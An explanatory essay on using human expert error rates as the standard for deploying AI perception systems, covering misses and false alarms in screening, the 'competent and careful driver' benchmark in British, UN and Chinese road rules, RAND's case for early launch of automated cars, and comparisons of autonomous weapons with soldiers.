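# Human expert error rates as the standard for deploying AI perception in high-stakes settings

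## What is compared when a machine's perception is measured against a person's

A perception system is software that identifies what is present from sensor data such as camera images, radar returns or sound. People use these systems to detect pedestrians in front of driverless cars, tumours in X-ray images, obstacles on railway lines and military targets in aerial pictures. All of them make mistakes, so someone has to decide what error rate is acceptable before people rely on the output. One common standard is the error rate of trained people doing the same job. The person, group or working practice whose error rate is used as the standard is called the comparator, and a machine that performs at least as well has reached parity.

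In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) advise developers of a cancer-screening system to set its error rates by considering what human experts achieve on the same task and how much human checking surrounds the system. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) call average human performance a promising basis for the safety targets of many systems that contain machine learning. Applying such a standard means comparing the machine's errors with a person's, and the first difficulty is how to count them.

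### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

A miss, or false negative, is a failure to report something that is present, and a false alarm, or false positive, is a report of something that is absent. Sensitivity is the share of cases containing the thing sought in which the observer reports it, and specificity is the share of cases without it in which the observer correctly reports nothing. The number of errors in practice depends on both figures and on prevalence, which is the share of all cases examined that contain the thing sought.

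All of these figures require a reference label, often called ground truth, which evaluators treat as correct when they count errors. The label may come from a biopsy, but very often it comes from another expert's opinion and may be wrong. Hawkins and colleagues cite a case in which one model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms once three retinal specialists adjudicated the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

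Most detectors produce a score for each case, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. In *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) changed the thresholds of three mammography systems used in Moscow. The highest sensitivity among them rose from 72% to 99%, and the lowest specificity fell from 75% to 48%. The software flagged more cases but was no better at telling diseased breasts from healthy ones.

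Suppose a person and a machine each read the same scans, 100 from people with a disease and 10,000 from healthy people.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80% | 95% | 20 | 500 | 520 |
| Machine | 90% | 90% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |

The person makes about half as many errors as the machine, but the machine misses half as many sick people. Summary scores do not settle which performs better, because each weights misses against false alarms differently. The person scores higher on overall accuracy, which counts every error equally, by 95% to 90%. The machine scores higher on Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, by 0.80 to 0.75. At this prevalence, one percentage point of sensitivity corresponds to one sick patient and one point of specificity to a hundred healthy people, so the index weights a miss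 a hundred times as heavily as a false alarm.

The machine makes 10 fewer misses than the person but raises 500 more false alarms. It is the better reader only if a miss does more than 50 times the harm of a false alarm. Statisticians express this trade-off as net benefit, which *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* defines as TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1−t). TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, n is the number of cases, and t is the risk of disease at which acting on a patient is just worth the harm. The two readers tie when t/(1−t) is 1/50, or t is about 2%.

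People who have to live with the results differ widely on whether a miss is 50 times worse than a false alarm. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered 72 patients and 50 health professionals a choice between a standard CT scan of the bowel and an imaginary one with sensitivity ten points higher and lower specificity, where every false alarm meant a needless colonoscopy. The median participant would accept 2,250 extra false alarms to find one more cancer. The median was 4,250 among patients and 1,250 among professionals. To find one more polyp, a growth that may later turn cancerous, the median participant would accept 6. The machine in the example comes out well ahead if misses are weighted by any of the cancer figures, but behind if they are weighted by the polyp figure.

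I would not lean on either number as a fixed price, though, and neither should a regulator.

The participants tolerated a fall in specificity of 45 points for cancer and 15 points for polyps, a threefold difference. Most of the gap between 2,250 and 6 arises because cancer was much rarer in the scenarios, with a prevalence of 0.2% against 25% for polyps. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, put similar choices to 1,018 British adults, and the rounded coefficients of their model imply that one miss weighs about as much as ten false alarms. At that ratio, the person would do better than the machine in the example. But the survey listed deaths from cancer separately, so the ratio leaves out much of the harm of a miss.

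A change in prevalence can also reverse the result, even if neither reader changes. If the same two readers read 100 diseased and 100 healthy scans, a mix more typical of a test set than of a clinic, the person makes 25 errors and the machine makes 20.

A cleaner comparison, where possible, is to raise the machine's threshold until it gives the same 500 false alarms as the person, and then count its misses. If it still misses fewer than 20, it is better however the harms of misses and false alarms are weighted. If it misses 20, the two have equal skill at that setting, and the original difference was in how readily each raised an alarm.

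### From a correct perception to a good outcome

The scan example concerns single perceptions, which are judged by whether the thing was there and whether the observer reported it. Other comparisons may use performance on the task, such as whether the driver or doctor responded correctly, or outcomes, such as crashes and cancers found too late.

Even for single perceptions, a raw count of errors is a poor measure of danger, and a detector with fewer errors could be the more dangerous one. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, point out that standard scores penalise a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane as heavily as a missed car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. They calculate the braking that each error would require. For a stationary object this is v²/(2(R − vt)), where v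 is the car's speed, R the distance and t the reaction time. At 8 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an object 10 metres ahead requires braking of 4.2 m/s², and one 50 metres ahead requires 0.7 m/s². On two public driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of perception errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. Those thresholds are a matter of judgement, and the researchers offer the method for screening failures before the whole driving system is tested.

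A system may also detect an object without identifying it. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

A wrong response can end harmlessly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, stopped one morning in Austin, Texas, for a school bus with its red lights flashing. The car's software asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The incident would count as a failure in a tally of lawful responses but would not appear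 in a tally of crashes. Five human drivers passed the bus during the same stop, so the car broke the law but did no worse than most of the people around it. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports, because most of the known violations came after the company said it had finished a software fix. The defect concerns cars that pass a bus after first slowing or stopping, which suggests that the problem lies more in how the cars respond than in whether they detect the bus.

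Eleven days after the Austin incident, the reverse happened in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old stepped out between stopped vehicles near a school, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but struck her, causing minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the system detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed the car to under 6 mph before contact. The company's model estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the carперceived and braked better than a good driver would have, but still hit her. However, the comparison appears to assume that the human driver approached at the same speed. The braking figures don't show whether a careful person would have been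 driving at 17 mph past a queue of cars outside a school.

Medicine has a longer scale for the same purpose. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-level version, running from technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, through changes in doctors' decisions, to patients' health and the cost to society. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that the scale's originators considered each level necessary but none sufficient alone. Correctly identifying a cancer on a scan does not help the patient if that cancer would never have caused harm. Antonissen and colleagues reviewed the evidence for 173 radiology products on the European market up to March 2023. Of the 421 papers added since an earlier review, 57% dealt with diagnostic accuracy and about 24% with any of the four higher levels. Large trials in breast screening have appeared since, but for much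 of the field, claims that AI matched radiologists referred to how well it read images.

Engineers can connect the levels if they have a model of everything around the detector. Dong and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident, to work back from a tolerable accident rate to a tolerable rate of misclassification. The accuracy of the resulting target depends on the accuracy of the tree.

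### Who the comparator is

The average practitioner is the most obvious benchmark and the easiest to defend, since a machine that matches it is no worse than current practice. On the road, that average includes drivers who are tired, distracted or drunk. A competent practitioner, one who is qualified and paying attention, is a higher standard, and some legal benchmarks for driving use it.

Machine-learning engineers often compare a model with the best expert to estimate how much the model can still improve, a purpose that has little to do with safety. Some errors are unavoidable because the available evidence is ambiguous. If 30% of patients with identical-looking scans have the disease, the reader who makes the fewest errors will call them all healthy and be wrong 30% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all cases is the Bayes error, which *Is the Performance of My Deep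 Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) defines as the best achievable expected error. Clark and Clark (2019), in *Deriving a Quantitative Relationship Between Resolution and Human Classification Error*, treat expert human error as a good approximation to the Bayes error in perception problems, and suggest using the average error of the top five specialists for reading an X-ray.

Human error on the same images is only an upper limit on the Bayes error, the lowest error achievable, since a machine may use patterns that people overlook. Clark and Clark themselves accept that models can exceed human level. The lowest achievable error may still be too high for use. If the images are too blurred for anyone to read, matching the best specialist on them doesn't make a machine any safer.

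It is harder for a machine to outperform a team of readers than a single reader. Suppose that two people, each with the 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity of the earlier example, read every scan, and that a flag from either counts as a positive. If their errors were independent, together they would make 4 misses and 975 false alarms. The machine, with 10 misses and 1,000 false alarms, would do worse than the pair on both counts, even though it missed half as many sick people as either reader alone. Real readers tend to make errors on the same difficult scans, so the pair's actual advantage would be smaller. But where two readers are the existing practice, showing that a machine matches one reader does not show that it matches that practice.

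The last candidate is a person working with the machine, which is often the arrangement that goes into service. Its error rate can't be calculated from the separate rates of the person and the machine, because the person may catch the machine's mistakes or may defer to it. In Austin, the software sent the right question to a human, who answered it incorrectly.

Even with the same comparator, a regulator could require parity, a tenth of the human error rate, or non-inferiority, a statistical finding that the new method is not worse than the old by more than a margin fixed beforehand. Each requirement depends on knowing the comparator's own error rate. Researchers can measure that rate for a defined disease that a biopsy can confirm. It is much less clear that they can measure it when the observer must name whatever is there, including kinds of things nobody listed in advance.

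## The case for matching a careful and competent person

Lawmakers who write rules for driverless cars have mostly avoided measuring human perception. They compare the car's driving as a whole, including the braking and steering that follow from what it perceives, with that of a person usually described as a "competent and careful driver", meaning someone attentive, skilled and sober. Supporters of this benchmark think a driverless car may go on the road once it is at least as safe as that person.

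### Why this driver

Part of the argument is that society already tolerates the risk that good drivers pose. In a joint report on automated vehicles in January 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, took the view that a self-driving feature need not cope with a meteor strike or an aeroplane landing on the motorway. A human driver could struggle with these too, and people tolerate that risk.

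This tolerance has limits. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales sent 3,214 people to prison for causing death or serious injury by driving. Society has failed to stop the harm that drunk and reckless drivers do, but it punishes the drivers and does not accept the harm. When a driverless car crashes, there is no driver to punish. The Law Commissions pointed out that if ministers set a low standard for machines, an occasional collision of the kind a drunk or disqualified driver causes would become an acceptable part of automated driving. On this reasoning, society has accepted only the risk that remains when people drive properly.

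How much stricter this standard is than the average depends on how much harm bad driving does. Suppose that drunk, drugged, tired and distracted driving makes up 10% of all miles and causes 40% of crashes. The other 90% of miles then produce 60% of crashes, so attentive and sober drivers crash at two thirds of the average rate. A car that only matched the average would crash 50% more often than they do. The Law Commissions suggested a similar calculation with real data, which would remove all deaths and injuries caused by drivers who were unlicensed, disqualified, drugged or over the alcohol limit. This is difficult because the miles those people drove must also be removed, and nobody records them. The calculation would also still include crashes caused by sober, licensed drivers who were looking at their phones.

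Lawyers may also like the phrase because they already use it. British courts treat driving as careless if it falls below what they would expect of a competent and careful driver. The UK government's *Connected and automated mobility 2025* lists the Law Commissions' recommendation that someone who has just taken the wheel back from a machine should have a defence to a driving offence if they met the standard "reasonably expected of a competent and careful driver". But courts apply the phrase to one incident after the event, with evidence about what happened, so their past judgments are much less help to an official approving a car, who has to apply it in advance to millions of journeys.

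Delay is another argument against a higher standard, and the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper on safety principles for driverless cars in Britain, relies on it heavily. Officials expect that a higher standard would add British requirements to the international ones, slow approvals and postpone the safety benefits. They also note that nobody has defined a standard above the competent and careful driver. When the department asked people to describe one, many of the behaviours they listed were also suggested for the ordinary standard.

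The argument from delay is weaker than it seems. It holds only if the cars that a higher standard keeps off the road would have been safer than the people driving in their place. It is also just as strong an argument against the competent and careful standard. In the Law Commissions' consultation, the developer Five AI warned that setting too high a standard at the outset would deny the public the benefits of the technology. The carmakers' trade body said much the same in support of a lower standard, a net improvement on existing accident statistics. Anyone who accepts the argument therefore needs a separate reason not to choose a lower standard. The best available reason is the one given earlier, that nobody should have to accept drunk or reckless driving from a machine.

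### How far road law has adopted it

The people Britain consulted did not agree on the benchmark. The Law Commissions offered them three candidate standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

Of 89 respondents, 25% chose the competent and careful driver as the standard, 6% chose a driver who causes no at-fault accidents, and 27% chose the average driver. The other 43% proposed variations or something else. Cycling UK, a charity, wanted self-driving cars never to drive in a way that would lose a learner points in a driving test. Thatcham Research, which tests cars for insurers, wanted the standard to be a competent driver using the most advanced driver assistance on sale. The Law Commissions concluded that the choice was political and left it to ministers.

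The government of the day then proposed the competent and careful driver as the standard. The Department for Transport reported that 56% of respondents to that consultation were in favour and 39% against. Several respondents wanted a more ambitious standard. Others doubted that the cars could meet the proposed standard, or that it would reduce collisions.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The draft statement, on which the department consulted from June to September 2026, sets equivalence with these drivers as the minimum. Of its ten principles, the closest to perception is that vehicles should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively".

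A company running a pilot without a safety driver already has to meet the benchmark. Under the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), officials check this by reviewing the company's safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They also audit the company's processes and run spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation.

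In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted two parallel rules, one for each of the treaties under which countries agree them. One of the rules, UN Regulation No. 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members of the text on 30 July, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object within six months.

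The other rule is a global technical regulation. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, established it by consensus on 24 June, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on the vehicle-regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The vote does not change national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the American road-safety regulator's request for views on the draft, says each party is expected to start adopting some or all of the text in its national rules or explain in writing why it cannot.

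The draft UN regulation that British officials quote calls for safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver", though the sentence begins "As a general concept", which leaves much open to interpretation. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the draft separately requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer could therefore match the human driver's safety and still fail to comply, for instance if its cars had a known and easily fixed defect.

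China's first mandatory safety standard for highly automated cars takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and cars that need no person within a set area. Both must be as safe as a "qualified and attentive human driver" doing the same driving, in the English wording of China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). A Chinese delegate told a UN working party in January that the standard builds on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' page on the draft, *ADS* (2026).

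### Turning the phrase into a test

Testing a car against this driver requires specifying what the driver does. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs driving tests, worked with the vehicle approval agency to turn its assessment framework for driving examiners into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. The draft safety principles follow the same approach and cover five broad themes: controlling the vehicle, noticing and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to conditions.

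Recruitment guidance from the Department for Transport (2025) describes how would-be examiners are themselves tested. They drive for about 45 minutes on various types of road and carry out one reversing manoeuvre. For about five minutes, they describe aloud what they observe and how they are prioritising the risks. An assessor marks them on 12 competencies.

A test like this can catch bad driving that happens to hurt nobody, which counting crashes would miss. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin would have failed for breaking traffic rules. But a short drive shows very little about rare mistakes. Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, told the Law Commissions that the average driver has an accident about once every 50,000 hours, a rough figure from US statistics. At that rate, an average driver has about a 1 in 67,000 chance of an accident during a 45-minute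 drive. Even a driver ten times as dangerous would almost always finish the drive without one.

Examiners can accept a 45-minute sample of a person's driving because they already know a lot about people. Someone who notices cyclists in town will very probably notice one on a country lane. The same may not be true of a perception system, so 45 minutes of driving is weaker evidence about a machine. British officials use the competencies only as a supporting assessment in the pilots. Even so, the Department for Transport predicts that if automated vehicles show the right behaviours, they will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers and road safety will improve, which only experience on the road can confirm.

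RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering a different definition for assessing automated lane-keeping systems. It would define a competent and careful driver as someone proficient enough to enter the training programme for Dutch driving examiners. This is close to using an expert as the comparator, since many people who passed an ordinary driving test and have driven carefully for years would presumably not get in. Two authorities can therefore use the same phrase for drivers of quite different ability.

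Engineers can also use a mathematical model of a driver in place of a person. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping and took effect in 2021, has two such models for three kinds of motorway event. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes their purpose as separating the collisions a system should prevent from those it could not reasonably prevent. In one of the models, the driver begins to assess the risk when a car in the next lane has drifted 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane. The assessment takes 0.4 seconds, and braking starts 0.75 seconds later. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

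Suppose a car cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second more slowly than the car behind it. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the modelled driver starts to brake, 5.5 metres while the braking builds up and 3.9 metres at full braking, or about 21 metres in all. The collision counts as preventable, and the automated system has to avoid it, only if the gap is longer than that. A machine with the same brakes that began braking after half a second would need only about 14 metres, but the benchmark would not require it to avoid collisions when the gap is between 14 and 21 metres. This is one reason critics call human comparators unambitious.

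In 2022 Waymo published a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the developing conflict. The company tested this model and its own software in computer reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, putting each in the place of a driver responding to someone else's mistake. The modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 84%. The software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%. The difference in crashes avoided is only 12.5 percentage points, and Waymo built both the model and the software. The software has also changed a great deal since, so the result is now mainly useful as an example of the method. Waymo's estimate for the Santa Monica collision is the same kind of comparison.

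### Does the law use a human error rate?

Road law holds machines to a level of driving rather than to the error rate of human experts. Its operative wording does not specify a sensitivity, a specificity or a permitted number of misses.

The British government considered setting a numerical safety target for self-driving cars and decided against it. People had suggested requiring a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or performance similar to that of the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport replied that early fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions. Crash figures become available only after officials have had to decide whether to authorise the cars. Either target would have been a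 crash rate, which depends on much more than perception.

The reference-driver models represent perception as a delay. The driver in Regulation No. 157 needs 0.4 seconds to assess a risk but never overlooks one, and never brakes for a shadow. Waymo's modelled driver is defined as looking at the conflict. Both drivers have a miss rate of zero because the modellers left misses out, not because anyone measured that rate in people. This makes the modelled drivers more attentive than any real one, but it doesn't help someone decide how often a pedestrian detector should be allowed to fail.

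There are decent reasons to keep perceptual error rates out of the law. As the earlier braking example showed, some misses matter far more than others, and a single permitted rate would treat them all alike. Some newer systems also have no separate perception stage, because they are "end-to-end", meaning that one AI model does everything from perception to decision. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) records that Japan proposed in October 2026 that UN experts examine such systems. An end-to-end system may never produce a separate statement that a pedestrian is present. An inspector would then have nothing to mark as a miss and could judge only how the car moved.

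A manufacturer can still set an error rate for its detector and defend it in the safety case. It could work backwards from a tolerable accident rate, as Dong and colleagues do with their fault tree. But that figure would be the manufacturer's own, and it could be calculated without measuring how often human experts fail to see things.

### The complaint that the phrase is vague

Because the benchmark has no number, critics can say it means whatever the user wants. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's summary of responses to a 2025 British call for evidence, reports that some respondents argued that comparison with human drivers risked setting a poorly defined or unambitious standard. Others saw no practical, evidence-backed way to make the comparison at scale. The trade body techUK doubted that a direct comparison could be fully meaningful, because data on human driving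 are incomplete and do not match the conditions in which a given car operates. It added that people in different countries may understand "careful and competent" differently.

Defenders reply that people can recognise careful and competent driving. Members of the public in government workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, but they could readily describe the behaviour it refers to. Some respondents to the call for evidence wanted to add measurable criteria, such as how a self-driving car manages its speed and whether its decisions take account of the possible consequences. The draft safety principles also partly address techUK's complaint about data. Under them, anyone who compares a self-driving car with human drivers should use comparable places and circumstances, and drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. But crash records include all drivers, so someone would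 still have to filter or model the data to get figures for such drivers.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed amendment to the guidance on the new UN regulations for automated driving systems. The amendment describes the careful and competent driver as a "general concept and technology-neutral comparator". Each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, taking national differences into account. It may use a reference driver, a list of behaviours or both, and no approach is presumed better. The guidance as a whole could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

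These replies show that manufacturers and regulators can give the phrase a specific meaning, but they may not all give it the same one. A manufacturer that chooses both the driver and the method of comparison has an incentive to choose a driver its system can match. How strict the standard is will depend largely on whether approval authorities are willing to reject a driver that is too easy to match.

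Another reply is that the benchmark matters most after approval. HORIBA MIRA, an engineering company, told the Law Commissions that a safety standard can only be "a guiding philosophy" before deployment, because nobody can compare accident rates until the cars are in wide use. The Law Commissions agreed that the standard would be used mainly after deployment, so they recommended one that regulators could measure. The draft principles of 2026 do not yet provide such a standard and add no safety outcomes to the two in the Act, although ministers will have to report every year on how the cars perform against both outcomes.

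The phrase also doesn't specify what kind of car the careful driver is driving, which was the point of Thatcham Research's proposal. According to China Daily, 70.5% of new passenger vehicles sold in China in the first half of 2026 had combined driver assistance. If such systems help competent drivers avoid collisions, a benchmark based on an unaided driver will gradually fall below what ordinary careful people achieve in the cars they own.

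## The case for beating the average person

A less demanding view is that a machine should go into service once it does less harm than the people it would replace actually do, counting the harm done by those who are tired or drunk. This is close to the average-driver option in the Law Commissions' consultation.

### Who would otherwise be driving

When a self-driving car is kept off the road, the usual mixture of good and bad drivers makes its trips instead, not just careful and competent ones. In the earlier example, attentive and sober drivers crashed at two thirds of the average rate. A car that crashed at 80% of the average rate would fail the careful-driver standard, yet it would have a fifth fewer crashes than ordinary drivers over the same miles.

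Strictly, this reasoning supports comparing the machine with whatever it replaces, which may not be average driving. A car that mostly takes people home from bars replaces more dangerous driving than average, while a robotaxi that draws its passengers from buses replaces a much safer form of travel.

Death rates depend on the vehicle as well as the driver. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine automated cars with a death rate 10% below that of the existing fleet, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. Each of these cars would be safer with a person driving, so the favourable comparison with older cars is no reason to let the computer drive. Driver assistance provides some evidence that automation can make a car more dangerous. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by the researcher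 Noah Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an adjusted crash rate 11% higher with it on than off.

Total harm also depends on how much people use the machine. If automated cars have 10% fewer crashes per mile but lead people to travel 15% further, total crashes rise by 3.5%.

### What waiting costs

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so delaying the introduction of safer cars could lead to many deaths. The best-known estimate comes from *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. The study compared allowing automated cars on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

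*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates annual deaths with and without automated cars from a user's assumptions. These include the growth of travel, the safety of ordinary cars, how fast automated cars spread and improve, and whether owners can upgrade them. The researchers ran 500 scenarios. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that, in the short term, introducing the cars sooner saved more lives than waiting under nearly all conditions. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

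RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the scenarios:

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Year of launch | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch, against the average driver | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Year the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

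A rough calculation shows where the 1.1 million comes from. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly annual deaths times the share of miles that automated cars drive times their safety advantage. If annual deaths stay at 37,000, cars that are 10% safer and drive 5% of all miles save 185 people a year. Cars that are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles save 26,640. Nearly all the lives saved therefore depend on the cars spreading and improving sooner because they launched sooner, rather than on their being slightly better than people at launch.

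The argument therefore needs a third step, that systems improve through use. RAND reasoned that cars learn from driving many miles on varied roads, and that small test fleets gather those miles slowly. If cars could improve quickly without wide deployment, waiting would do little harm. Kalra and Groves called that combination implausible, but they could not test it with their model because it was one of the model's inputs.

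Developments since 2017 have weakened this assumption. Nobody began selling driverless cars to the public in 2020. Waymo's driverless cars travelled about 39 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, according to IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers. At the average American rate of one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have had about half a fatal crash over that distance. Yet *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) notes that by October 2025 Waymo was reporting 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, one company with a tiny share of the country's traffic achieved an improvement as large as the one RAND's early-launch scenario spread over 15 years. A period of waiting therefore looks less harmful than it did in 2017, but still not beneficial, because the best result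 for waiting in RAND's scenarios was a tie, and Waymo still needed public roads to learn on.

Kalra herself did not recommend launching at the first sign of an advantage. She warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. Cruise, a rival of Waymo, later shut down its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, although its data claimed a large safety advantage, as Koopman recalled in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing automated vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the work.)

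A deeper problem with relying on future improvement is that it justifies too much. If an early launch saves hundreds of thousands of people later, it could be worth launching cars that are 10% *worse* than human drivers. At 5% of all miles, they would kill an extra 185 people a year, a small number compared with the lives eventually saved. Koopman and Widen object that this would transfer risk from future road users to present ones. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* discusses a similar objection based on drug trials: the fact that people would die of cancer anyway does not excuse harm done while testing a new treatment. Unlike pedestrians, patients in a trial have also usually agreed to take part. Supporters of the average standard can refuse to go below human performance, but they then need a reason other than the number of lives saved.

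### Germany's positive balance of risks

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a group of 14 experts appointed by the transport minister, concluded that the state may license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, which it called "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, risks that no available technology can remove are not a reason to keep the systems off the road. The commission did not specify careful drivers or exclude drunk ones, so the natural reading is that the benchmark is human driving as it actually happens. Koopman and Widen report that the German car industry has since used the idea as its main guide to acceptable safety.

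The commission's rule is that introducing automated driving systems *may* be ethically required if they can reduce harm. Some accounts overstate this, such as Traffic Technology Today's summary that automated driving is "ethically necessary" if it causes fewer accidents than people do. The commission also doubted that the state should force anyone to use these systems, and it put the protection of individuals above "all other utilitarian considerations", which fits awkwardly with a test based only on total harm.

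### Soldiers as they actually are

Some lawyers make a similar argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and many opponents of these weapons believe that machines will never do so as well as people. Heller (2023) replies in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that these critics have an idealised soldier in mind.

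Heller's example is a soldier who meets children playing with realistic toy guns while their mother looks on in fear. To hold his fire, the soldier must read her expression correctly, see that the children are playing and infer that they are not taking part in the fighting. A calm observer might manage this. Heller then supposes that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours, is terrified of dying and has recently seen a friend killed. Heller thinks the machine should be compared with this recruit, who is very likely to make a mistake. More training may not help much, since in one simulation of air defence on a ship, experienced officers showed the same biases as trainees.

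*Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Heller, describes a case from Afghanistan in which American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass, mistook them for men and their sickles for guns, and opened fire. They killed one and injured four, all aged between 6 and 17. The paper also cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost.

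These cases show that soldiers make terrible mistakes, but we cannot calculate an error rate from them. The figure of 27 out of 35 depends partly on how few vehicles the Iraqis destroyed, and it leaves out every time a gunner correctly held fire. Trabucco and Heller accept that nobody has systematically compared soldiers with machines. They propose breaking each legal duty into perceptual and reasoning tasks, measuring both on every task, estimating how far each could improve, and identifying the situations in which each does better. Until someone does this, their view that machines will eventually outperform soldiers in some kinds of combat is a forecast. One machine they cite is a security scanner that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying through a doorway with nearly 95% accuracy, which is a much easier task than recognising a sickle in a field.

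Heller wants people to certify before an attack that a weapon can carry out its mission "at least as well as human soldiers". But the alternative to using a machine is less clear in war than on the road. Without a driverless car, someone will probably drive the same journey, whereas without an autonomous weapon there may be no attack at all. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection is that lower casualties would make it easier for democracies to go to war, though he adds that most modern weapons have had the same effect. A weapon that makes fewer mistakes per attack could still kill more civilians if armies used it more often.

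### When total harm falls but cyclists suffer

Suppose human drivers in some country are involved in 1,000 road deaths a year, and automated cars would replace all of those drivers. The cars' software is very good at detecting other cars but often misses cyclists.

| Deaths a year | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 700 | 500 | −200 |
| Pedestrians | 200 | 180 | −20 |
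| Cyclists | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 830 | −170 |

The total falls by 17%, so the cars easily beat the average. Cyclist deaths rise by half.

Anyone who counts only total deaths should approve these cars. But the argument began with a comparison to what would happen without the machine, and cyclists would be safer without it. They face extra risk so that people in cars can face less. Someone who cycles occasionally and drives every day might still gain overall, but someone who only cycles would not.

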